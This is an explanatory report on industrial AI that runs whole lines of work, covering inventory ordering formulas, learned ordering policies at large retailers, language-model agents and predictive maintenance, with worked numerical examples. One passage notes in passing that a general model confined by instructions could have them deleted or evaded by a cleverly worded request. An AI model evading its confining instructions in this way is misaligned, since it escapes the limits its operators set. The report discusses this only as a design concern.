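# Narrow AI systems with broad-seeming competence in industry: supply-chain optimisation, predictive maintenance and the question of general intelligence

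## What is meant by a narrow system that seems general

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one clearly defined kind of work, such as forecasting sales or detecting worn bearings. General intelligence, in a person or a machine, is the ability to do, or learn to do, almost any kind of mental work. Some industrial systems fit neither definition well. They forecast, plan, act and give reasons across a whole line of work, such as running a supply chain or keeping machines in repair, but do nothing outside it. People disagree about how these systems relate to general intelligence, and the answer affects what companies should build and how far to trust it.

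In an invented but ordinary case, a wholesaler sells spare parts for water pumps from one warehouse. On Monday its software predicts that customers will buy about 400 shaft seals a week, compares that with the seals on the shelf and on the way, and orders more from a factory overseas. On Thursday, when the shelf holds 600 seals, the shipping line reports that an earlier order, due in a week, will arrive nine days late. The software books air freight for 400 of the delayed seals and sends the manager a note explaining that the shelf would otherwise have been empty for about five days and that the freight costs less than the sales at risk.

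A separate program can do each of these steps, though a person who did them all would seem to understand the business. A statistical model extrapolates from past sales to make a forecast. An operations research (OR) rule, a decision formula derived from a mathematical model of the problem, turns the forecast into an order. A search program lists the available shipments with their costs and arrival times and picks the cheapest one that will arrive in time. A language model, or just a template with blanks, puts the numbers into sentences. Neither the search program nor the forecasting model can do the other's job. A shared database and a schedule connect the programs.

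Observers often infer general competence from a range of skills, which works well when they are judging people. Someone who can forecast, buy, reroute and explain has nearly always picked up those skills through a wider ability to learn, so her employer could reasonably expect her to cope in a hospital pharmacy after some training. Software can have the same four skills with or without that wider ability, and people who see it only in the warehouse may be unable to tell which.

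A system can seem general without using recent technology. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) describes a 2011 proposal for aircraft parts with sensors attached. When the system predicted that a part was wearing out, software connected to the sensor would find a replacement and schedule the service by negotiating with the suppliers' software. The system would have covered both maintenance and purchasing, and it was proposed more than a decade before a chatbot could have done the job. Xu and colleagues also sort supply-chain automation into three levels, from data entry up to assembling a whole supply chain. They note that the levels reflect the complexity of the process, so software at the bottom level can be just as sophisticated as software at the top.

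### The basic terms

Industry writers often define narrow AI too tightly to cover these cases. Immerman (2020), in *An introduction to industrial artificial intelligence*, describes it as systems programmed for "a single task", but his examples include driving a car, which involves several tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), more usefully defines a narrow system as one that handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". The phrase "set of tasks" covers the pump wholesaler's software. This report uses the term "domain-bounded system" for such software, meaning an AI system that does several linked tasks within one line of work.

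General intelligence is harder to define. Morris and colleagues trace the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Gubrud meant systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, so industrial work was part of the idea from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. The book *Artificial General Intelligence* emphasises the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built. OpenAI's charter defines the term as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The same machine can fit one of these definitions better than another. Software that ran every factory and warehouse in the world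 but could learn nothing new would come close to meeting Gubrud's definition but would fail the book's.

Systems can be compared more precisely by measuring performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task, usually compared with skilled people. Morris and colleagues rank most systems against adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with fluent writers of English. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do, or learn to do, at a given level of performance. A system can rank high on one measure and low on the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, which performs near the top of the scale but has almost no generality.

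Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. The DeepMind scheme grades it separately from generality, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out in its comparison of AGI definitions. The two are easy to confuse because a system that works alone all night looks broadly capable.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's definition would exclude the aircraft-parts software of 2011. A broader definition suits industrial systems better, in which an agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, whatever technology it runs on.

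### Specialised models and confined general models

Suppose two wholesalers run identical warehouses. One uses specialised models, which are trained only for their domain and have no skills outside it. The other uses a confined general model, which is a general-purpose model, usually a language model, whose instructions, tools and permissions keep it to one domain. It can read the stock database and submit orders up to a spending limit, and it has instructions to decline everything else. On a normal day, the two systems might place the same orders.

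The specialised system is limited by what its model can do, whereas the confined general model is limited by the arrangements around it. If a user asks both to draft a tenancy agreement, the specialised system cannot process the request. Its forecasting model accepts and returns only sales figures, and no change of settings will make it produce a contract. The confined general model can very probably write the agreement, but a paragraph of instructions stops it. An administrator could delete that paragraph in a minute, and a cleverly worded request might get around it.

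Many real systems will combine general-purpose and narrow models, for instance a language model that calls a specialised forecasting model and passes the forecasts to an ordering formula. Such a system still contains a general-purpose model, which is what matters in most disputes about generality and safety.

A confined general model is hard to rate, and two Google DeepMind papers suggest different answers. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its instructions and tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this oddly makes the intelligence attributed to a model depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. By the same reasoning, a model would look less intelligent under tight restrictions than without them. Morris and colleagues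 hold that a definition of AGI should consider what a system can do, regardless of whether anyone has deployed it to do so. On that principle, the restrictions do not reduce the model's generality.

Each approach seems right for some purpose. A warehouse manager who wants to know whether the orders will be sensible should test the whole system. Someone who wants to know what could happen if the restrictions failed, or whether the system is evidence of progress toward general intelligence, has to look at the model inside.

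### From ordering formulas to language-model agents

People used mathematics to manage stock long before they used AI. In 1913 Ford Harris, an American engineer, published a formula for the order size that best balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of holding stock. Operations research became a discipline during and after the Second World War. From the 1960s, as Xu and colleagues recount, planning expanded from the shop floor to the whole firm and later to the whole supply chain. An operations research rule can give excellent orders when its assumptions hold, but nobody thinks it has a mind.

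The expert systems of the 1980s came closer to seeming general. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The best-known industrial example, XCON at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, checked customers' orders and worked out which components each computer needed. These programs could give reasons by listing the rules they had applied, which made them seem knowledgeable. But they did not scale well, because people had to write and maintain every rule, and Xu and colleagues report the same complaint about later supply-chain software that encoded expert judgement.

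Research on supply-chain agents began in the 1990s. Xu and colleagues reviewed 132 papers, the earliest from 1993. In a typical design, one program announces a task, other programs representing suppliers or hauliers submit bids, and the first program awards the work. Some of these systems did well in trials. A route-planning system of this kind at a German newspaper producer handled changes in the printing schedule better than the existing central planning system, according to its developers. SAP, the business-software company, demonstrated a prototype that estimated the probability of running out of an item and sent a replenishment signal when that probability passed a threshold. Procter & Gamble then used agents in its planning through SAP's software.

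Most companies did not follow. Xu and colleagues cite reasons that Mařík and McFarlane listed in 2005. Agents cost more to deploy than a central system, and engineers preferred central control. The field had no common standards for exchanging knowledge between firms, the systems scaled poorly, hardly anyone sold a finished product, and companies worried about trust and security. Xu and colleagues add that research teams built one-off designs without shared benchmarks, and that nobody had studied how to stop one agent's failure from spreading to others.

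Machine learning advanced mostly separately from agent-based systems. Companies trained models on sales records to forecast demand, and on temperature and vibration readings to estimate remaining useful life, which is how long a machine or part can run before it fails. As late as 2021, Xu and colleagues judged that agent-based supply-chain work had not yet adopted these advances, apart from a few experiments. Industrial agents therefore took actions but learned little, and people still had to act on the trained models' predictions.

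Language-model agents, which spread from about 2023, may close that gap. In *HELICASE*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system of these agents that searches the web and works out who supplies what to whom. They argue that language models directly address the barriers that held back older agents, because the new agents start with broad knowledge, communicate in ordinary language, use tools flexibly and can be combined without specialist programming.

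The argument is only partly convincing, because the list of barriers has changed since 2005. Long and colleagues attribute four barriers to the 2021 review: the cost of designing and debugging agents, poor scaling, fragile coordination, and rules that do not generalise. Cost and scaling were also on the 2005 list, but that list included trust, security and a preference for central control, which are now missing. Language models do least to remove the trust and security barriers, and may even raise them. Long and colleagues themselves cite work warning that language-model agents can inherit managers' biases and make confidently wrong decisions unless something verifies their output.

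Language models have clearly added a possible explanation for broad-seeming competence. Before them, a system that covered a whole line of work was almost certainly an assembly of specialised parts. Now it may have a general-purpose model at its centre, and the buyer may not be able to tell whether it does.

### How far companies have deployed them

Use of AI in supply chains in 2026 is widespread but shallow. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025 and found that only 17% of their organisations were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI. The other 83% were applying it to particular uses or scaling it up gradually. According to a Gartner analyst, few organisations had truly embedded AI in their core operations, even among the leading ones that had made money from it. The sample leans toward large firms,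 since an earlier Gartner (2026) release on what appears to be the same survey gives a minimum annual revenue of $250 million. In that release, Gartner also identifies old systems and workflows, more than the AI itself, as the greatest source of friction.

The trade outlet CCJ reports, in *Gartner survey reveals fragmented AI implementation prevents scalability*, that only 17% of supply-chain AI pilots scaled successfully. Gartner's own release gives 17% as the share of organisations redesigning their processes. These may be separate findings, or one may be a misreport of the other, so the figure for pilots deserves little weight.

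In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat data reported in the Brussels Times article *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of businesses. Systems that run a supply chain or plan maintenance must be a fraction of the total.

None of this measures autonomy well. Xu and colleagues doubted that surveys could, because managers do not see which low-level functions their software has automated, and the software is mostly proprietary. A firm may also run automatic ordering on an old operations research rule and never think of it as AI. The most striking figure is Gartner's (2026) forecast that by 2031 AI will enable supply chains to resolve 60% of disruptions without human intervention.

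### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether a system's ability to run a whole line of work has anything to do with general intelligence. Some think general intelligence is competence in enough domains, so each domain a system masters brings it closer. Others reply that skill in one domain comes from data and engineering particular to that domain and is no step toward a system that can learn new ones. A third group is less concerned with this question and argues that companies and governments should build specialised systems instead of general ones, because specialised systems can deliver most of the benefit with less of the danger.

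## How an autonomous supply-chain system decides

An automatic ordering system repeats a loop for every product in every warehouse, usually each day or each week. It records the stock, forecasts demand, sets a target stock level, places an order and receives deliveries. The steps stay much the same whether an operations research rule, a trained neural network or a language model produces the numbers.

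### The ordering loop

Suppose the pump wholesaler also sells rubber gaskets and orders them every morning from a factory that delivers four days later. This delay is called the lead time. The system first counts the 300 gaskets on the shelf and the 150 in transit. If it left out those in transit, it would order the same goods again every morning until the first delivery came. Many human players of the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, make this mistake, as Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*.

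The system then forecasts demand. The simplest forecast is the average of past daily demand, here 100 gaskets. The system also needs a measure of how much demand varies. A standard deviation of 20 means that customers want between 80 and 120 gaskets on about two days in three.

The system then sets a base-stock level, which is a target for stock on hand plus stock on order. Each order brings the total back up to the target. If the target is too high, money is tied up in unsold stock, and if it is too low, customers go elsewhere. The right level depends on the profit on a unit, p, and the cost of holding an unsold one, h. Suppose p is $4 and h is $1.

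Consider adding one more gasket to the target. It earns p if a customer wants it and costs h if nobody does. If F is the probability that demand stays within the target, the extra gasket earns p(1 − F) on average and costs hF. It is worth adding as long as the first amount is larger. The two are equal when

F = p/(p + h).

Operations researchers call this ratio the critical fractile. Here it is 0.8, so the wholesaler should hold enough stock to cover all demand four times out of five.

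A standard formula turns that probability into a number of gaskets:

S = m(L + 1) + z s √(L + 1)

S is the base-stock level, m is the mean daily demand, s is its standard deviation and L is the lead time in days. The symbol z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to the critical fractile, assuming normally distributed demand (a bell curve). For a fractile of 0.8, z is about 0.84.

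The first term is the demand the system expects before tomorrow's order arrives. Today's order arrives in four days and tomorrow's in five, so the stock on hand and on order this morning has to last five days, which is why the formula uses L + 1 instead of L. The second term is the safety stock, a reserve for days when customers buy more than expected. It grows with the square root of the number of days because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. Total demand varies only about 2.24 times as much over five days as over one.

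With the wholesaler's numbers, S = 100 × 5 + 0.84 × 20 × 2.24, or about 538. The wholesaler has 450 gaskets on hand or in transit, so the system orders 88.

The same forecast can lead to different orders, depending on costs and profits. If the profit on a gasket were 19 dollars, the critical fractile would be 0.95, the target about 574 and the order 124. If the profit were 1 dollar, the system would hold no safety stock and would order 50.

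The system then updates its records as goods arrive and customers buy. Suppose that 60 of the 150 gaskets in transit arrive that day and customers buy 110. The next morning the shelf holds 250 and another 178 are on the way, for a total of 428. The target is still 538, so the system orders 110, the number sold the day before. In practice it would also add the new day's demand to its history and recalculate m and s, so the target would change slightly.

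*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula but adds a cap on each order of one day's average demand plus a margin, or about 133 gaskets here. The cap keeps a burst of high demand from producing a huge order.

According to Baek and colleagues, the formula is exact only when demand is normally distributed and delivery is immediate. It becomes an approximation when there is a lead time and customers do not wait for an item to be restocked. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% of shoppers were willing to delay a purchase when an item was out of stock.

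Lost sales also distort the forecast. If the gaskets run out at noon after 60 sales, the records show 60, although customers may have wanted 100. A system that treats sales as demand will forecast too little, order too little and run out again.

### Policies learned from past sales

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts to raise that score. For inventory, training produces a policy, which is a function that takes the recorded facts about a product and returns an order quantity. This function, usually a neural network, replaces the formula in the middle of the loop, while counting stock and receiving goods continue as before. The policy is a specialised model in this report's terms.

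A half-trained policy would make expensive mistakes on real customers, so Madeka and colleagues, who worked mainly at Amazon, trained theirs on historical data. They assumed that a retailer's orders do not affect demand, prices or lead times. Under this assumption, customers would have wanted the same number of gaskets last March whatever the wholesaler had ordered, so a program can replay that month with different orders and calculate the profit from each. Where an item had sold out, the researchers estimated demand from the number of people who had viewed its web page. Because the arithmetic of stock is simple and exact, the program could also calculate how a small change in the policy's neural network would have changed the total profit, and adjust the network to increase it.

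The assumption is weakest for a very large buyer in a crisis. In Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, Linwei Xin, who studied ordering at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, says that if a retailer doubled its usual order during a lockdown, the lead time might rise by 30% and the share of the order the supplier could fill might drop by 20%. One of the Alibaba algorithms therefore included a model of the supplier's response.

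Madeka and colleagues first tested their policy on past data, training it on 104 weeks of records and scoring it on 19 later weeks. On their scale, a buyer who knew the future would score 100. A standard operations-research formula scored about 65, and the learned policy scored 79. A version of the formula with a better adjustment for lead time scored 74, achieving nearly two-thirds of the learned policy's improvement without any learning.

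The researchers then ran a field test on 10,000 products for 26 weeks, randomly assigning each product to the learned policy or to the company's existing system. Inventory was about 12% lower (±6 percentage points) under the learned policy, and revenue did not measurably change. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the policy beat the existing system. But that system used the standard formula, so the test does not show how much of the saving the improved formula would have achieved.

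*A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a network used by the Chinese online retailer JD.com that learned from worked answers instead of trial and error. For each past ordering date, the researchers calculated which order would have been best given what happened afterwards, then trained the network to predict that order from what the company had known at the time. In a 30-day experiment in spring 2020 covering 9,308 products, the cost of holding stock and the cost of running out both fell by more than 25% compared with JD.com's existing method. Madeka and colleagues object that answers worked out in hindsight ignore how uncertainty should affect an order. For example, a buyer who knew the future would need no safety stock.

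### The return of the formula

All three companies have since brought more inventory theory or explicit forecasting back into their networks. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes a successor that feeds its sales forecasts directly into the inventory decision, so analysts can check whether a bad decision began with a bad forecast. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon built mathematically derived properties of the best policies into the network.

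Alibaba went furthest in deployment. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary reinforcement learning was too sensitive to its hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as how large each adjustment should be. Testing one set of hyperparameters on Alibaba's data took about 24 hours. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), earlier research had also found that reinforcement learning matched good OR rules on some classic inventory problems only after extensive tuning.

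Xie and colleagues solved much of the problem by having the network produce a base-stock level instead of an order. The system then subtracts the stock on hand and on order, as in the gasket example. The network calculates this level from recent demand, longer-run demand, two forecasts and a constant, and sets the weight of each. Because the level scales with a product's demand, one network can handle both an item that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000. Alibaba's earlier version needed a separate model for each group of similar products.

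The added structure makes obvious blunders less likely, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is already full, though in principle it rules out no policy the network could otherwise learn. In a test on past data, using the same learning method without the structure raised the share of days out of stock by about 10 percentage points and kept goods in the warehouse about six days longer.

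The results in live use are positive, but smaller in the wider rollout than in the first trial. In July 2024, Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, average time in stock fell by 9.5 days and products ran out less often. However, the company had picked these products because their inventory was in bad shape, and products in unusually bad shape tend to improve anyway. In April 2025, Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Xie and colleagues compared the results with a simulation of the previous algorithms and found that time in stock fell by one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in how often products ran out.

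Alibaba estimated the saving in capital costs at about 13.3 million yuan a year, assuming average inventory worth 5 billion yuan. The saving is modest, and the estimate comes from a simulated comparison made partly by the company's own staff. The policy's scale is better established, with more than a million combinations of product and warehouse covered by October 2025.

### What a language model adds

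Formulas and trained policies use only the inputs that someone has prepared for them. A note from the gasket factory that deliveries will take six days this month has no effect on an order until someone changes the lead time, L, from 4 to 6. A language model can read the note and make the change.

The agent that Baek and colleagues built can also use general knowledge about products and dates. It receives a product description, the date, the stock figures, the demand history and the output of an OR rule. Its instructions explain how the rule works and where it fails. For instance, the rule gives old and recent sales equal weight and cannot detect a missing shipment. The agent returns an order quantity with its reasons and can save a short note for the next round, for example that deliveries are taking three periods instead of the promised one. From the product description and the date, it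 can infer that swimwear will sell better in summer, which the OR rule could learn only from past sales.

Language models can also help turn a manager's request into an optimisation problem. A shop owner may know that she "doubles before holidays" without being able to state her holding cost or say whether customers wait when an item is out of stock. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) describes a system in which one language model asks questions until it has filled in a table of costs, lead times and limits. Conventional algorithms do all the optimisation, using the table to calculate a policy, and a second language model explains the policy in everyday terms. Duan and colleagues tested the system mostly on a language model trained to imitate small-business owners, including their vague and inconsistent answers, so its value to real owners is less certain.

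Negotiation is harder to assess. A language model could in principle bargain by email with any supplier's sales staff, whereas the bidding agents of the 1990s needed compatible software on both sides. But suppliers may treat a language model differently from a person. In a field experiment with a trading company, *AI and Procurement* found that suppliers quoted higher wholesale prices to chatbot buyers than to human ones. The gap narrowed when the chatbot signalled that it used a smart recommendation system. The experiment measured price quotes, which leaves open whether a language model could negotiate a lower price.

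### Three ways to combine a language model with an OR rule

A company that wants both the language model's reading and the rule's arithmetic has to choose which of them makes the final calculation. In one arrangement, the language model supplies the rule's inputs. It reads the factory's note about six-day deliveries and sets L to 6. The formula then raises the base-stock level from 538 to about 745 and the order from 88 to 295, which a cap would spread over several days. A planner can easily check this change by comparing the 6 with the factory's note. But the language model can change only what the rule has an input for, so if the 150 gaskets in transit were lost at sea, the formula would keep subtracting them every morning.

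A language model that can override the rule avoids that problem. The rule's output is 88, but the model reads that the shipment is lost, removes the 150 gaskets from the count and orders 238. It can also replace a good order with a bad one, for example by treating a few busy days as a lasting rise in demand.

The language model can also decide alone, without a rule. This design is the simplest to build, and Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues used it for their AI players in the Beer Game.

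Baek and colleagues compared the arrangements in simulations. With Gemini 3 Flash, letting the model supply inputs to the rule worked best when lead times were fixed, and letting it override the rule worked best when shipments could be late or lost. On average, both arrangements beat the model or the rule alone. The best choice for a company may therefore depend on how reliable its suppliers are.

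When Gemini 3 Flash decided alone, it hardly adjusted for profit and holding cost, although it was given both. A good buyer holds more stock when the critical fractile is higher, because running out is then more costly relative to holding stock. As the critical fractile rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of periods that ended with stock left over rose by about 13 percentage points under the OR rule, but by only 3 with Gemini 3 Flash alone.

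Duan and colleagues also favour leaving the calculation to conventional algorithms. Their combined system had 32.1% lower inventory costs than GPT-4o (a 2024 model) deciding alone. Giving GPT-4o the exact costs and lead times did not help, so the problem was its calculation, not missing information. They describe this as a hard ceiling on what language models can do, which is too strong a conclusion from one older model. In Baek and colleagues' tests, the newer Gemini 3 Flash deciding alone did somewhat better on average than the simple OR rule.

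### Which orders go out without a planner

In most companies, a person still makes the final decision. According to Baek and colleagues, software usually recommends an order and an expert accepts, adjusts or rejects it. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) describes a recent case, a convenience-store chain where the software recommends orders to the stores that have it.

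Alibaba's buyers could once ignore the algorithm, but *AI vs. human buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose orders were final. During the trial, from August 2020 to November 2021, the company divided the work by type of product. According to Chicago Booth, algorithms took over all the slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes, which rarely sold but took up buyers' time. Human buyers kept the top sellers and the products with frequent promotions and price changes, because those required coordination with marketing. They also continued to deal with suppliers, who sometimes share information that isn't in any database. By the end of the trial, algorithms were reordering more than half of the products.

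That division had changed by 2025. The policy that Xie and colleagues describe reorders everything that Alibaba itself stocks and sells on its Tmall platform, including the top sellers, whose stock time it reduced the most. Its inputs now include upcoming promotions. Xie and colleagues mention no step at which a planner approves an order, and no category of order that goes to a planner. They also do not say who now deals with the suppliers. Managers still set the goals by entering targets for product availability and stock turnover, which the system converts into the score that the policy learns to maximise.

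The automatic part covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, but its only output is an order quantity. The policy does not choose suppliers, negotiate prices or book air freight for a late shipment, as the pump wholesaler's software did. Language models could take on some of that work, but Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that most supply-chain uses so far have been single tasks, such as forecasting demand.

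## How predictive maintenance decides

Much like an ordering system, a maintenance system can act now at a known cost or wait and risk a larger one. Suppose one of the pump wholesaler's customers is a waterworks with 200 pumps whose bearings wear out.

The waterworks could repair each pump after it fails. This policy needs no data and gets the full life out of every bearing, but the pumps stop without warning. It could instead adopt a calendar policy and replace every bearing once a year. This prevents many failures due to age, but most of the discarded bearings still have years left, and a badly fitted one may fail within a month. Repair by condition means measuring each pump and replacing the bearing when the measurements show damage. Predictive maintenance also estimates how long the damaged bearing will last, so the repair can wait for a convenient time.

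The best policy depends on the part, so *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) oversimplifies when it presents these policies as a progression in which costs fall and equipment runs more of the time. A sensor isn't worth fitting to a five-dollar lamp, and a fixed schedule works well for parts that wear at a steady rate. Condition-based repair is worthwhile only if damage can be detected early enough to act on and the system doesn't raise too many false alarms.

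### From sensor readings to a work order

The chain begins with the sensors. An accelerometer on the pump's casing measures vibration thousands of times a second, while slower sensors record temperature, pressure and motor current. The system also needs the pump's speed and load, because even a healthy pump vibrates more when it works harder.

Raw vibration data are bulky and noisy, so software summarises each stretch in a few numbers, called features. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, reduced 200,000 rows of readings from a bearing test to about 4,000 rows of features. For each vibration channel they kept the overall strength of the signal, its spread, its largest swing and its kurtosis, which measures how spiky it is. A small crack in a bearing clicks sharply whenever a ball rolls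 over it, and these clicks can raise the kurtosis before the overall vibration gets noticeably stronger.

Anomaly detection compares the features with the machine's normal behaviour. It needs records of healthy running but no examples of failure. If a pump's vibration at a given speed averages 2.0 millimetres per second with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reading of 3.2 is four standard deviations above average, and the system raises an alarm. A more elaborate detector might predict each sensor's reading from all the others and raise an alarm when the actual reading differs too much from the prediction.

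An alarm indicates only that something has changed. Diagnosis identifies the fault, and it needs either engineering knowledge or labelled examples of each fault. Suppose the pump's shaft turns 25 times a second. If the shaft is out of balance, the pump vibrates 25 times a second. If the outer ring of a nine-ball bearing has a crack, the pump clicks about 90 times a second, because the balls circle at roughly 40% of the shaft's speed and each one hits the crack once per lap. An engineer can write these patterns as rules, or a classifier can learn them from data, though the classifier can't identify a fault that was missing from its training examples.

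The system then estimates the machine's remaining useful life. The simplest method extends a trend to a limit. If a pump's vibration is 3 millimetres per second, rises by 0.5 a week and must not exceed 7, the pump has about eight weeks. Damage often accelerates, so a straight line tends to overestimate the time left. Another method trains a model on the histories of machines that failed. For any moment in a history, the correct answer is the time left until the failure, and the model learns to predict it from recent readings. With either method, the estimate is more useful if it includes a range or a probability.

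To choose when to repair, the system needs costs as well as probabilities. Suppose a planned repair costs $4,000 and a failure costs $20,000, including the lost output. The waterworks has planned stoppages in two weeks and in six weeks. The model gives the bearing a 5% chance of failing before the earlier stoppage and a 40% chance of failing before the later one. The expected cost is 0.05 × $20,000 + 0.95 × $4,000 = $4,800 for the earlier date and $10,400 for the later one. Waiting would get four more weeks out of the old bearing, but if a bearing lasts 200 weeks on average, those weeks are worth only about $80, so the waterworks should repair the pump in two weeks.

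The final step is the work order, which lists the machine, the suspected fault, the parts, the technician and the deadline. Writing it requires data on spare parts, staff and production plans. A two-week warning is much less useful if the replacement bearing takes four weeks to arrive. The technician should record what was actually wrong, because that record can become a labelled example for the diagnosis model.

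Some systems in use cover only part of this chain. *Machine Learning in High Volume Media Manufacturing* (2024) describes software that looks for leaking valves on a production line. When it estimates the probability of a leak at above 85%, it emails the station and the pressure difference to an expert, who works out what is wrong.

### What false alarms cost

Failures are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. The 200 pumps run for 50 weeks a year, which makes 10,000 machine-weeks, and 50 of these end in failure. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the failures, or 45. Its false alarm rate, the share of healthy machine-weeks it wrongly flags, is 2%, which gives 199 false alarms over the 9,950 healthy machine-weeks. Only 45 of the 244 alarms, about 18%, are correct.

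The detector is still well worth having. If the waterworks waits for failures, it pays 50 × $20,000 = $1,000,000 a year. With the detector, it pays $122,000 for 244 inspections at $500 each, $180,000 for 45 planned repairs and $100,000 for the five failures the detector missed, a total of $402,000. Repairing every pump once a year would cost $800,000, plus $20,000 for each failure that happened anyway.

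Each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate adds about 100 inspections, or $50,000. The saving disappears at 1,395 false alarms, a rate of about 14%, when only about 3% of alarms indicate a real fault. That 3% follows from the costs. An inspection costs $500 and, if it finds a real fault, saves the $16,000 difference between a failure and a planned repair, so it is worth making whenever the chance of a real fault is higher than 500/16,000, or 3.1%.

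By this rule, the 85% threshold for valve leaks would be much too high for the waterworks, which would miss many faults worth a $500 inspection. It could be right for a factory that has to stop a production line to check a valve.

The example assumes that alarms come early enough, that inspections always find the fault and that technicians keep responding. The last assumption is doubtful when technicians find nothing on four visits out of five. The example also leaves out the price of the sensors and software, although the $598,000 saving would cover nearly $3,000 per pump per year.

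Field evidence for savings like these is weak. *IoT and Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) reports that at several industrial test sites, machines failed over 42% less often with predictive alerts than with calendar inspections. This is the right comparison because many firms already service machines by the calendar. But the study compared downtime and costs before and after the sites installed the system, so other changes at the sites may explain part of the improvement. The savings were also clearest in the second and third months, which is early to judge machines that may run for years between failures.

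Ubidots' *Predictive Maintenance*, a vendor's guide, quotes a survey that found a larger gap. Factories that relied on predictive and preventive maintenance reported 52.7% less unplanned downtime than those that mostly repaired machines after failure. The survey combines prediction with servicing at fixed intervals, so it can't show what prediction adds. Well-run factories may also be more likely to use both. Neither result is as convincing as Amazon's inventory trial, which assigned products to the new system at random.

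### Why failure records are scarce

A model that predicts remaining life learns best from machines that ran until they broke, which companies try hard to prevent. If the waterworks' detector works as described, the number of pumps that run to failure drops from 50 a year to five. The other 45 histories end in a repair and show only that the bearing lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such records censored. Some methods can learn from them, but a censored record contains less information than a complete history. The repairs also change the data that later models train on.

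The few failures are then split among many causes. Fifty failures with ten causes give an average of five examples per cause, and a pump of another make may fail differently.

Even when machines fail, researchers seldom get the data. Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, note that most machines in service lack the right sensors and that owners often can't share their records for commercial reasons. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found that only 53 mentioned how the machines failed and only one included work orders or other operational context.

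### NASA's simulated engines

NASA responded to the shortage by simulating failures. Its C-MAPSS data, named after the Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation software that generated them, describe jet engines that wear out. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008) explains that each simulated engine starts with a random amount of wear. Part of the engine then loses airflow and efficiency at an exponential rate, and the simulator calculates the resulting sensor readings.

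Each row of data describes one flight, with three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. There are four main subsets. The easiest has 100 training engines, one type of fault and one flight condition, while the hardest has 249 training engines, two types of fault and six flight conditions. The training records continue until the engine fails. According to the official description, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, the test records stop some time before failure, and the task is to predict how many flights remain.

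Researchers usually cap the correct answer at 125 flights:

target = min(remaining flights, 125)

A nearly new engine shows little sign of whether it will last 180 flights or 250, so the cap removes the need to predict which. NASA's scoring rule penalises overestimates of remaining life more than underestimates of the same size. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, an engine adds exp(d/10) − 1 to the score when the prediction is too long and exp(−d/13) − 1 when it is too short. Lower scores are better. A prediction 20 flights too long adds 6.4 points, one 20 flights too short adds 3.7, and one 50 flights too long adds 147. A few badly overestimated engines can therefore make up most of the total.

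Accurate forecasts show that sensor readings contain information about remaining life and that a model can extract it from noisy data. In *Forecasting remaining useful life* (2019), a neural network's average error was about 60% lower than that from assuming every engine had the average remaining life. It was also 37% lower than that of a random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, even though the random forest used carefully prepared features.

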